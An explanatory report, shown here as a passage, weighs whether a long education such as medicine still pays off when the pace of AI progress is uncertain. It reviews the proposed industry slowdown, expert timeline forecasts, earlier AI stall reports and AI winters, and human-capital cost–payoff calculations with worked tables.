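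The companies can't simply agree to slow down together, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* calls what he wants an antitrust waiver.

President Trump has shown little interest in providing that support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for legislation, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him. Unless he changes his mind, a strong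 federal law looks unlikely before his term ends in January 2029. A student who enters medical school in autumn 2027 would then be halfway through the second year.

His administration has still taken some steps. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports outside evaluators, and the government has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In June it used export controls to ban Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the podcaster Liron Shapira welcomed the ban as proof that a government can stop a model, but complained that the government had acted clumsily and from bad motives. The ban didn't last, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Still, the episode suggests that a serious accident could bring restrictions much sooner than the votes needed to override a veto would imply.

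China's reaction was hostile. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the September proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei had asked for a slowdown and tighter controls on chip exports to China in the same essay.

Unless Chinese companies slow down too, American companies' lead limits how long they could delay AI progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind. If they kept up their pace while the Americans slowed down, they would take the lead and the frontier would then advance at their speed, so the total delay would be six to seven months. ChinaTalk thinks this is too pessimistic, because Chinese companies advance partly by learning from American models and would be 13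 to 14 months behind if they couldn't. On that estimate, the longest possible delay might be about a year, which barely reaches the lower end of Amodei's hope.

An agreement between the two countries could slow progress further, but each would need a way to catch the other cheating. The New Indian Express compares the problem with arms control. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training the next AI model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

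### Self-serving, or too weak?

Some critics see the plan as a way to protect Anthropic's business. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that the outside evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that strict rules would favour companies that can afford large legal teams, and that nobody would restrain the officials who could shut a model down.

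Amodei's rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups but not one that catches up. METR refuses to take the companies' money, but that answers only part of the complaint about evaluators. Rules that protected the leading companies could still slow AI, so the charge that they would do so is more about who would benefit than about how much time the rules would add. If the charge is true, Anthropic would probably support only a slowdown that left its lead intact, which rules out a long one.

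Other critics consider the plan much too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He supposes, optimistically, that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then delay it by only 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each wait.

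Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is far longer than the American lead allows and would therefore probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate from there. The group's "Plan A" includes a joint pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale because it needs world leaders to set politics aside. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

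### Delays measured against ten years of study

If AI would take over most of a specialist's work in 2039 without a slowdown, the medical student who qualifies in 2037 would have two years of specialist work. Anthropic's postponed pretraining would add only weeks, unless the company extends the delay well beyond January, and it may not slow progress at the frontier at all. A legal wait of 60 days would add about four months by Gould and Bostock's estimate. Even Amodei's extra year or two would leave the student with at most four years.

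Only a much longer delay would change the decision. If an international agreement delayed AI by ten years, the same student could expect 12 years of work as a specialist. As of December 2026, no government had proposed such an agreement. A shared limit on capability could last as long, but the companies that favoured one had not yet agreed on what to measure.

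## Expert forecasts and the record of earlier predictions

Nobody knows when AI would take over most of a specialist's work if progress didn't slow. In 2026, expert forecasts for AI that capable ranged from 2027 to the end of the century. Few surveys include a question about whether progress will slow, so a student has to infer the chance of a slowdown from these dates and the accuracy of earlier predictions.

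### Forecasts made in 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) forecast on 13 November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The main reason for the shorter forecast was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. Patel also cited Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

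Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a more cautious forecast two weeks later, in a discussion published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He thought full automation was equally likely to come before or after 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. They disagree mainly about whether AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

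Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

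The research group AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents saw a 50% chance of this by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2059 in the 2022 one. All 1,580 respondents had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Only 10% of those invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents people from frontier companies, which publish less than they used to.

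### Questions that ask about a slowdown

None of these surveys included a question about whether progress would slow. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer in 2025, when it asked experts about scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), which leaves 49% for moderate.

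The Institute asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so the 28% is not quite a probability. An expert who was certain that the world would end up near the border between slow and moderate progress might also have answered 28%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. Someone who expected a plateau would still have had to pick it as the nearest option. The scenarios also describe how capable AI will be in 2030, not how fast it will be improving. If AI advanced rapidly until 2028 and then stopped, the panel might well vote for moderate progress.

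Patel made a more direct forecast in March 2025, giving AI a 10–20% chance of stagnating for at least fifty years, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025). Patel attributed almost all of that risk to the possibility that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was the wrong approach. Patel has since become far more optimistic about deep learning, so the figure would presumably be lower now.

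Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says that researchers could run into an unforeseen difficulty and fail to solve it quickly, according to Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. He considers this a clear possibility but an unlikely one, and does not give a number. He adds that it could cause a financial crash, because many investors are counting on steady advances. The resulting shortage of money could make the slowdown last longer than the original technical difficulty.

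Other forecasts apply only if there is no slowdown. Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows development down. A student therefore can't use this figure to judge how likely a slowdown is.

### The case that current methods will stall

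Yann LeCun objects that language models need far too much data. Transformer gives driving as an example. A teenager in Florida can get a licence after about 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change without predicting every word or pixel. An AI could try out actions in such a model and so need less real experience.

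Language models have improved greatly since LeCun began making this argument, but they haven't clearly overcome the weakness. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace a video editor. If LeCun is right, work that people learn from a few cases and a lot of practice, such as parts of medicine, may stay safe longest. That would help some specialists even if AI kept improving rapidly at everything else.

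In December 2023, Ilya Sutskever still thought developers had plenty of data. By 2025, he thought further progress depended on new research. The Stanford AI100 report, which a panel of 12 experts published on 10 November 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel thinks that developers are running short of new high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

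Events have supported part of this, since Anthropic attributes much of its recent improvement to algorithms. But OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026, which suggests that pretraining could still produce gains. Developers were able to improve data as well as collect it. In a study that Patel helped to fund, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did, and most of the gain came from improved filtering and synthetic data.

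Neither argument is a forecast of slower progress. In *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, Smith (2026) reports that the AI100 panel also wrote that if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five. The panel's warning that AI "is not yet paying its way" may matter more to whether progress slows, because investors could lose patience before researchers run out of ideas.

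Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers. Of these, 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years. At least 18% must therefore have held both views, doubting current methods while still expecting rapid progress.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has gone further than LeCun or Sutskever, arguing for years that neural networks reason unreliably about unfamiliar problems and that researchers need to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of mathematical breakthrough that came in September 2026, when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy". His case for combining methods has held up better,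 since models now routinely write and run conventional software to check their answers.

Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions in mathematics, as opposed to proving results. Patel replies that such questions matter less in AI research than in mathematics, because companies mainly want methods that work.

### The stall reports of 2024 and 2025

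In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large models. OpenAI had intended Orion to succeed GPT-4, but it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year and then removed the date from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written that December, also describes a rival explanation from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said that Claude 3.5 Opus worked well but that Anthropic used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost much less to run.

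According to *Understanding AI*, both accounts were probably true. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its best model, so a company with a far better one could have sold it at a high price. Nobody did, which suggested that the large models weren't much better.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which scored below o1, a model already on sale. GPT-5 followed in August and, according to Landymore, brought only marginal benchmark gains over its predecessor. The gains were probably small partly because OpenAI had released several reasoning models since GPT-4, so customers had already seen much of the improvement.

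Specialist forecasters also changed their views. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic, according to FutureSearch (2026). Google's Gemini 3 had already restored some confidence in November 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's chart that the capability score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about 8 points higher than that of Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

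A single model could have been an outlier, and Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. But in November METR included several newer models in its assessment and found that the faster pace had lasted.

The reports were probably right about pretraining, since OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell in those years. But it was a mistake to conclude that AI as a whole was stalling. Epoch AI estimates that progress had already sped up before the reports appeared. Someone who chose a degree in 2025 because of these headlines would have been counting on a slowdown while progress was speeding up.

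### The two AI winters

AI has gone through two major slumps, which researchers call winters. Historians usually date the first from about 1974 to 1980. Early programs handled small puzzles well but failed on realistic problems, where the number of possibilities grew too fast. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of the field for the British government's science funders. Britain and the American military's research agency both cut their support.

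The second winter lasted from about 1987 to 1993, though some historians put its end later. Companies had invested in expert systems, which applied rules that programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. Transformer describes one from the 1970s, for diagnosing bacterial infections. It had hundreds of rules but lacked any expertise that doctors couldn't put into words. Such systems were expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar situations. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and governments again reduced funding.

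Two AI winters have begun in the 70 years since researchers founded the field in 1956, a rate of about 3% a year. At that rate, the chance that another begins within five years is about one in seven. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two cases, and today's industry differs from the earlier one in ways that could make another winter more or less likely.

The most obvious difference from the earlier AI winters is revenue. The field depended on government grants before the first winter, and by the second it included companies with paying customers, but their market was tiny compared with today's. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, so they could continue a good deal of research even if investors withdrew. But that revenue can't pay for the current expansion, so a loss of confidence could still stop the growth of compute, even though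 AI companies would survive.

The AI winters were also slumps in funding and reputation more than in capability. In 1989, in the middle of the second winter, LeCun and his colleagues taught a neural network to read handwritten postal codes. Each winter lasted about six years, less than the ten it takes to train a medical specialist. People who began medical school in 1974 or 1987, when the winters began, had secure careers mainly because AI was weak both before and after the winters. If another winter began in 2028, hospitals would still have AI at least as capable as that of 2026.

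### How accurate forecasts have been

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

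The table combines some of Todd's examples with forecasts from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), *You Won't Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* (The Algorithmic Bridge, 2026) and *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026). AI Forecast Ledger is a website that grades prominent predictions.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
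|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Expert panel, 2025: AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Terence Tao, mathematician: a genuine advance on the Riemann hypothesis | 2050 or later | Proved in 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
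| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |

The forecasts that overestimated AI were mostly about work. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The only success was a prediction about a mathematics competition. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its 20% success rate isn't typical of forecasters. But Todd's results fit the same pattern, because he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026. A student has reason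 to expect AI to master tests sooner than experts predict and to take over jobs later than company leaders predict.

Todd also explains why the forecasts underestimated progress. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held and then became steeper. Many forecasters probably made the same error for the same reason, so their mistakes shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence. The forecasts were also tested only during eighteen months of acceleration, which doesn't show how well the forecasters would recognise a slowdown. Those who have since learned to follow the steeper trend would overestimate progress if it ended.

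### From arrival dates to the chance of a slowdown

A late date can mean that a forecaster expects slow progress, or that AI still has a long way to go. A simple calculation separates the two. Choose a year, and let L be the forecaster's probability that AGI has not arrived by then. Let N be that probability if progress continues at the recent pace, and S the probability if there is a slowdown. If p is the chance of a slowdown, then:

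L = p · S + (1 − p) · N

Solving for p gives:

p = (L − N) / (S − N)

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts saw an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20% chance by 2039, so L is 80%. The survey didn't ask for N or S. The table shows what a few assumed values would imply:

| N: AGI not here by 2039 at the recent pace | S: AGI not here by 2039 after a slowdown | p: chance of a slowdown |
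|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 75% |
| 70% | 95% | 40% |
| 78% | 95% | 12% |

Two experts can forecast the same late date for AGI and disagree about whether progress will slow. One may think AGI is close but expect something to delay it, while the other thinks it is far enough off to arrive late even without a slowdown.

Erdil is an example of the second kind. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records an earlier debate in which Erdil put rapid economic growth from AI around 2055 to 2060, because acting independently, common sense and physical work seemed much harder to automate than mathematics or programming. Erdil's dates have since moved closer, and in April 2025 Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) gave them as 2045 or later. Erdil also expected progress to continue in the near term, predicting along with the 2040 median that AI in 2027 would beat any video game on the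 online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The wording of a question can also shift the forecast date, even when expected progress is the same. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task, the 50% date was 2042, but when it asked about every occupation, the date was 2098. The researchers couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. A physician's work might be exposed to automation long before either date, since both dates are for AI that can do all work.

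Forecasts of a measured trend are more informative because the recent pace is known. In April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The Institute's median expert expected it to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. These forecasts imply that the horizon will double about every seven months through the end of 2026, then about every 34 months if "by 2030" means the middle of that year. Together, they imply a severe slowdown, though most of the experts may not have noticed because they answered the two questions separately.

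So far, progress has been faster than that prediction. METR measured a horizon of just over three hours for Mythos Preview before the survey closed. In October, Todd thought the horizon was on track to reach six hours by the end of 2026. From there, even a doubling every seven months would take it to eight hours by spring 2027, about three years ahead of the experts' median.

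## How to calculate the value of a long education when AI's pace is uncertain

To use a forecast of AI's progress, a student has to turn it into money and compare that with the cost of studying. Economists have had a method for this since the 1960s. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) described education as an investment in human capital, the knowledge and skill that raise what a person can earn. Students give up earnings now, and usually pay tuition, in return for higher earnings later. In *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, Ben-Porath (1967) used the same idea to argue that people mostly study when they are young because they have more years left to collect the return.

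Becker also considered an education that raises earnings for only a limited number of years, and noted that faster obsolescence shortens that period. He quotes an earlier economist, Alfred Marshall, who observed that nearly a generation passes between choosing a skilled trade and getting its full rewards, by which time the trade may have changed almost beyond recognition.

### A formula for cost and payoff

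The training premium is the extra yearly earnings that a qualification brings, and the erosion date is the year in which AI removes most of it. For simplicity, suppose that AI removes the whole premium at once on that date. The value of the education today is then:

Payoff = P · (e^(−rT) − e^(−rE)) / r

Cost = W · (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

T is the number of years of study, and E is the number of years from now to the erosion date. P is the yearly premium, and W is the yearly wage the student gives up. The discount rate, r, reflects people's preference for money now over money later. At 3% a year, a dollar received in ten years is worth 74 cents today. If AI removes the premium before the student qualifies, the payoff is zero.

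A student who trains for ten years, starting 15 years before the erosion date, gives up ten years of wages for five years of the premium. Without discounting, the premium has to be at least twice the wage to make up for that loss. Discounting raises that figure because the costs come before the premium.

The table uses a 3% discount rate and a 2027 start, so 15 years ends in 2042 and 20 years in 2047. The break-even premium is the smallest premium that repays the cost.

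| Length of study | Erosion date | Cost | Payoff | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2042 | 8.64W | 3.44P | 2.5W |
| 10 years | 2047 | 8.64W | 6.40P | 1.35W |
| 4 years | 2042 | 3.77W | 8.31P | 0.45W |
| 4 years | 2047 | 3.77W | 11.27P | 0.33W |

The five-year delay adds the same 2.96P to both payoffs, because both students would collect the premium from 2042 to 2047. But it raises the ten-year path's payoff by 86% and the four-year path's by only 36%. Someone who could earn $40,000 without a four-year degree needs a premium of about $18,000 with the earlier date and $13,000 with the later one. For many degrees, the delay would not change whether the premium is large enough. On the ten-year path, the delay nearly halves the premium the student needs.

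The earnings premium for medicine falls between the two break-even figures for that path. The White Coat Investor, a personal-finance website for doctors, lists average earnings of $275,000 for American physicians, though that figure is a few years old. A student who could earn $90,000 in another job would have a premium of $185,000, or slightly more than 2W. With a premium of 2W, ten years of study would lose money if the premium disappeared in 2042 and make money if it lasted until 2047.

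### How likely the delay has to be

With a premium of 2W, the student ends up 1.76W worse off if the erosion date is 2042 and 4.16W better off if it is 2047. If q is the chance of the later date, the study pays on average when:

q · 4.16 > (1 − q) · 1.76

This holds when q is above about 30%. The student doesn't need to think a delay likely, only likelier than that.

The 30% is the required chance of the later erosion date, not of a slowdown. AI would have to progress at half its recent rate for ten years to cause a five-year delay, but the later date could also arrive without any slowdown. A shorter delay could also be enough. With a premium of 2W, the student breaks even if the erosion date moves from 2042 to the middle of 2043. Four years of progress at half speed would cause a two-year delay, so the study would pay off, though not by much.

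A student who is unsure when the premium will disappear should average the payoffs across the possible dates rather than calculate the payoff for the average date. Suppose the premium is equally likely to disappear in 2037 or 2057. The average date is 2047, which would give a payoff of 6.40P. But the payoff is zero if the premium disappears in 2037 and 11.14P if it disappears in 2057, so the average payoff is 5.57P. Using only a forecaster's median date can therefore make a long education look more valuable than using the full forecast would.

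Most students would also want better odds than 30%, since at those odds they would lose money seven times in ten. Becker argues that education is an unusually risky investment because its owner can't sell it and can hardly borrow against it, and because the return comes so late that nobody knows much about what the world will be like by then. A student also can't spread the risk by training for many professions at once.

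### Risk and other students' choices

Caution about AI could itself change what a profession pays. In *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Palazzo (2026) models people who choose between 14 types of training, including the option of none. They judge each by its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed wage that they would accept in place of the uncertain one:

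Ω = E[w] − (ρ/2) · Var(w)

Here w is the logarithm of the wage, E[w] its expected value, Var(w) its variance, and ρ measures dislike of risk. Palazzo sets ρ at 2. If AI makes future pay uncertain by about 30% in either direction (one standard deviation), the variance is 0.09, and students treat the profession as if it paid about 9% less.

Some people choose safer professions, and the resulting shortage raises pay for those who stay in the riskier ones. In Palazzo's main simulation, architecture loses 4% of its workers even though AI is expected to raise demand for them. In professions with good prospects, newcomers compete for the same jobs and hold pay down. With Palazzo's settings, a small profession keeps roughly four-fifths of any expected gain in pay. A widely expected slowdown would therefore help a future specialist less than the formula suggests, unless a fixed number of medical school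 and residency places kept newcomers out.

After these adjustments, expected wages change by −6% to +6%. That range is a poor guide to what happens if AI removes a whole premium, because Palazzo took the expected effects from changes in the American government's employment projections between 2021 and 2024, which don't include such an outcome.

### Deciding again with three years left

A student who has already done most of the training needs a much smaller premium to break even. With three years left and 15 years until the erosion date, the student gives up 2.87W for a payoff of 9.21P, so the break-even premium is about 0.31W, an eighth of what a beginner on the ten-year path needs with the same date. The years already spent don't count, because the student can't get them back by leaving.

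Finishing a long education may therefore be worthwhile even if starting it was a mistake. Suppose a student starts in 2027 and, by 2034, is certain that the premium will disappear in 2042. Starting would have been financially worthwhile only with a premium of at least 2.5W, but finishing requires a premium of only 0.68W. If the premium is W, the student would regret having started but should still finish.

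### A delay and a freeze

AI may wear the premium down gradually instead of removing it in one year. Ben-Porath's model includes knowledge that loses value at a steady rate, and shows that this has exactly the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the premium shrinks at a rate δ from the start of the training, the formula becomes:

Payoff = P · (e^(−(r+δ)T) − e^(−(r+δ)R)) / (r + δ)

R is the number of years until retirement, or 43 for a student who starts in 2027 and retires in 2070. If the premium shrinks by 10% a year, the ten-year path needs an initial premium of 4.2W to break even. If a slowdown halves the annual decline to 5%, it needs 1.7W. The four-year path needs 0.83W at 10% and 0.43W at 5%. As before, slower AI progress helps both students but is far more likely to change the decision of the one on the longer path.

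A delay postpones every later loss, and a freeze, in which AI stops improving altogether, also makes any earlier losses permanent. Suppose that, without a slowdown, AI would halve a specialist's premium in 2035 and remove the rest in 2042. The table shows how different interruptions would affect the student who qualifies in 2037, with P as the premium before AI affects it.

| What AI does | Premium the student collects | Payoff | Break-even premium |
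|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops | Half, 2037–2042 | 1.72P | 5.0W |
| Stops for five years from 2035 | Half, 2037–2047 | 3.20P | 2.7W |
| Stops for five years from 2027 | Full, 2037–2040, then half until 2047 | 4.26P | 2.0W |
| Stops for good in 2035 | Half, 2037–2070 | 7.76P | 1.1W |
| Never affects the premium | Full, 2037–2070 | 15.52P | 0.56W |

The permanent freeze is worth more to this student than either five-year stop, because the student earns half the premium for 33 years. But it doesn't restore the full premium. A specialty with a premium equal to W would have comfortably repaid ten years of study before AI, but would not after a permanent freeze in 2035. If AI had already removed the whole premium when it stopped improving, the freeze would be worth nothing to the student.

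The two five-year stops differ only in timing, and the earlier one is worth a third more because it comes before the first loss. In the table, the premium also stops falling when AI stops improving. That assumption is optimistic because adoption of existing AI would continue.

The value of a long education would also depend on how reliable AI is when progress stops. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides whether to let its workers keep practising tasks that AI usually does. Practice reduces the firm's output now, and skilled workers cost more later, but they can take over when AI fails. The more reliable the firm expects AI to become, the less reason it has to support that practice. If progress froze while AI still failed fairly often, hospitals would have a lasting reason to employ people who can work without it, but if progress were only delayed, that reason would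 still weaken eventually.

### Wages, tuition and licences

The basic formula assumes that students earn nothing for ten years and pay no tuition. Both assumptions are wrong for medicine, but the errors roughly cancel. Residents earn a salary, and if it is half of what they could earn elsewhere, six years of it reduce the cost of the whole path from 8.64W to 6.20W. New physicians with an MD owe an average of $205,000, according to the White Coat Investor. Discounting that debt from the end of the fourth year to the start gives about $182,000, or 2W for a student who could earn $90,000 a year. With both corrections, the total cost is about 8.2W, and the required chance of the later date falls from 30% to about 23%. Debt is only a rough measure of tuition, because some students borrow for living expenses, which are already counted in their lost wages, and others pay tuition without borrowing.

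AI could change what trainees earn. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how routine work has funded learning early in a career. An apprentice accepts low wages, and the employer gets useful work in return for teaching. If AI does that work, someone else has to pay for the time spent learning, and a hospital might offer residents less. If it paid them nothing, the student's cost would rise by 2.4W, nearly as much as the student gains if the premium lasts two years past 2042.

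AI could also lower the wage that the student gives up. If AI halves what the student could earn without the qualification from 2032, while specialists keep earning 3W until 2042, the cost of studying falls to 6.64W. The premium, which is the gap between the two wages, widens from 2W to 2.5W, and the payoff by 2042 is 8.60W. Studying then pays off even with the early date, without any delay, because the alternative has become worse while the specialist's wage is unchanged. To judge a long education, a student therefore needs a forecast for the other job as well as for medicine.

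The premium might also rise. A specialist who treats more patients with AI's help may earn more, at least while each case still needs a specialist. AI might also reduce the return to schooling and raise the return to early work experience, a combination that *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) looks for in pay data. A residency combines schooling and experience, so the net effect on a physician's premium could be positive or negative.

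Licences can preserve a premium after AI can do the work. If a law requiring a physician's signature protects the premium from 2042 until 2047, the student gains 2.96P, the same as from a five-year delay in AI. But a legislature could withdraw that protection more suddenly than hospitals could replace their staff. A licence also protects the pay of those who have jobs better than it protects the number of jobs. If one physician can sign for the work of five, the other four may have a licence and no premium.

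The formula is too optimistic in one respect. It assumes that after the erosion date, a specialist earns the same as someone who never studied. But by 2042 that person would have had 15 years to gain experience and seniority, while the specialist might have to start at the bottom.

### Starting, waiting and leaving early

Students who enrol can leave later if the outlook worsens. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, Stange estimated that this option to leave makes up 14% of the value of the opportunity to attend college for the average American high school graduate. It is worth most to students of moderate aptitude, presumably because they are the least certain whether finishing will suit them.

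Greater uncertainty makes the option to drop out more valuable. Bertola (2022) shows in *University Dropout Problems and Solutions* that greater uncertainty also makes students more likely to drop out, so a high dropout rate needn't mean that enrolling was a mistake. Lee, Lee and Shin (2013) add in *The Option Value of Human Capital* that graduates can take jobs that don't require a degree, which limits their losses if their field pays badly. They argue that when people can either drop out or take such jobs after graduating, larger risks could lead more of them to enrol, even if they dislike risk.

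Most of this research is about what students can learn about themselves only by enrolling, such as whether they are able to finish. But they can follow AI's progress from anywhere, so waiting a year before enrolling is a real alternative.

Take the ten-year path again, with a premium of 2W and an even chance of 2042 or 2047. Suppose the student will know the true date after one year. These are the average gains, after all costs:

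| Plan | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Enrol now and finish whatever happens | 1.20W |
| Wait a year and enrol only if the date is 2047 | 1.48W |
| Enrol now and leave after a year if the date is 2042 | 1.59W |

Enrolling but being ready to leave is slightly better than waiting, because a student who waits and then gets good news has lost a year of a specialist's pay. First-year tuition above about 0.2W would make waiting better. For a student who could earn $90,000, that threshold is less than $20,000, and many American medical schools charge more.

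The bigger problem is that the student may learn when the premium will disappear too late for it to change the decision. If the student finds out after two years, the remaining years cost 6.70W, and the payoff is 6.88W even if the premium disappears in 2042. The student would stay either way, so the option to leave would be worth nothing. In this example the option loses its value after about 22 months, and a slowdown early in the course could take about that long to recognise. With a smaller premium, leaving would remain worthwhile for longer, but the education would also be a less attractive investment.

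A student can sometimes improve these odds by choosing training that is useful in more than one job. For instance, a medical degree without a residency may lead to work in research or business. Becker similarly argued that people who expect to spend only part of their time in an occupation do better with skills that are also useful elsewhere, although such skills are harder to find than specialised ones.

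### Benefits other than pay

People also study for reasons other than money. Becker's theory allows for this by adding "psychic earnings", his term for the monetary value a person puts on the enjoyment or satisfaction an activity brings. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) summarises research that links schooling with better health, more stable families and greater trust in other people. Much of that research concerns schooling in general, so it doesn't show that a tenth year of medical training has the same benefits as an earlier year of school.

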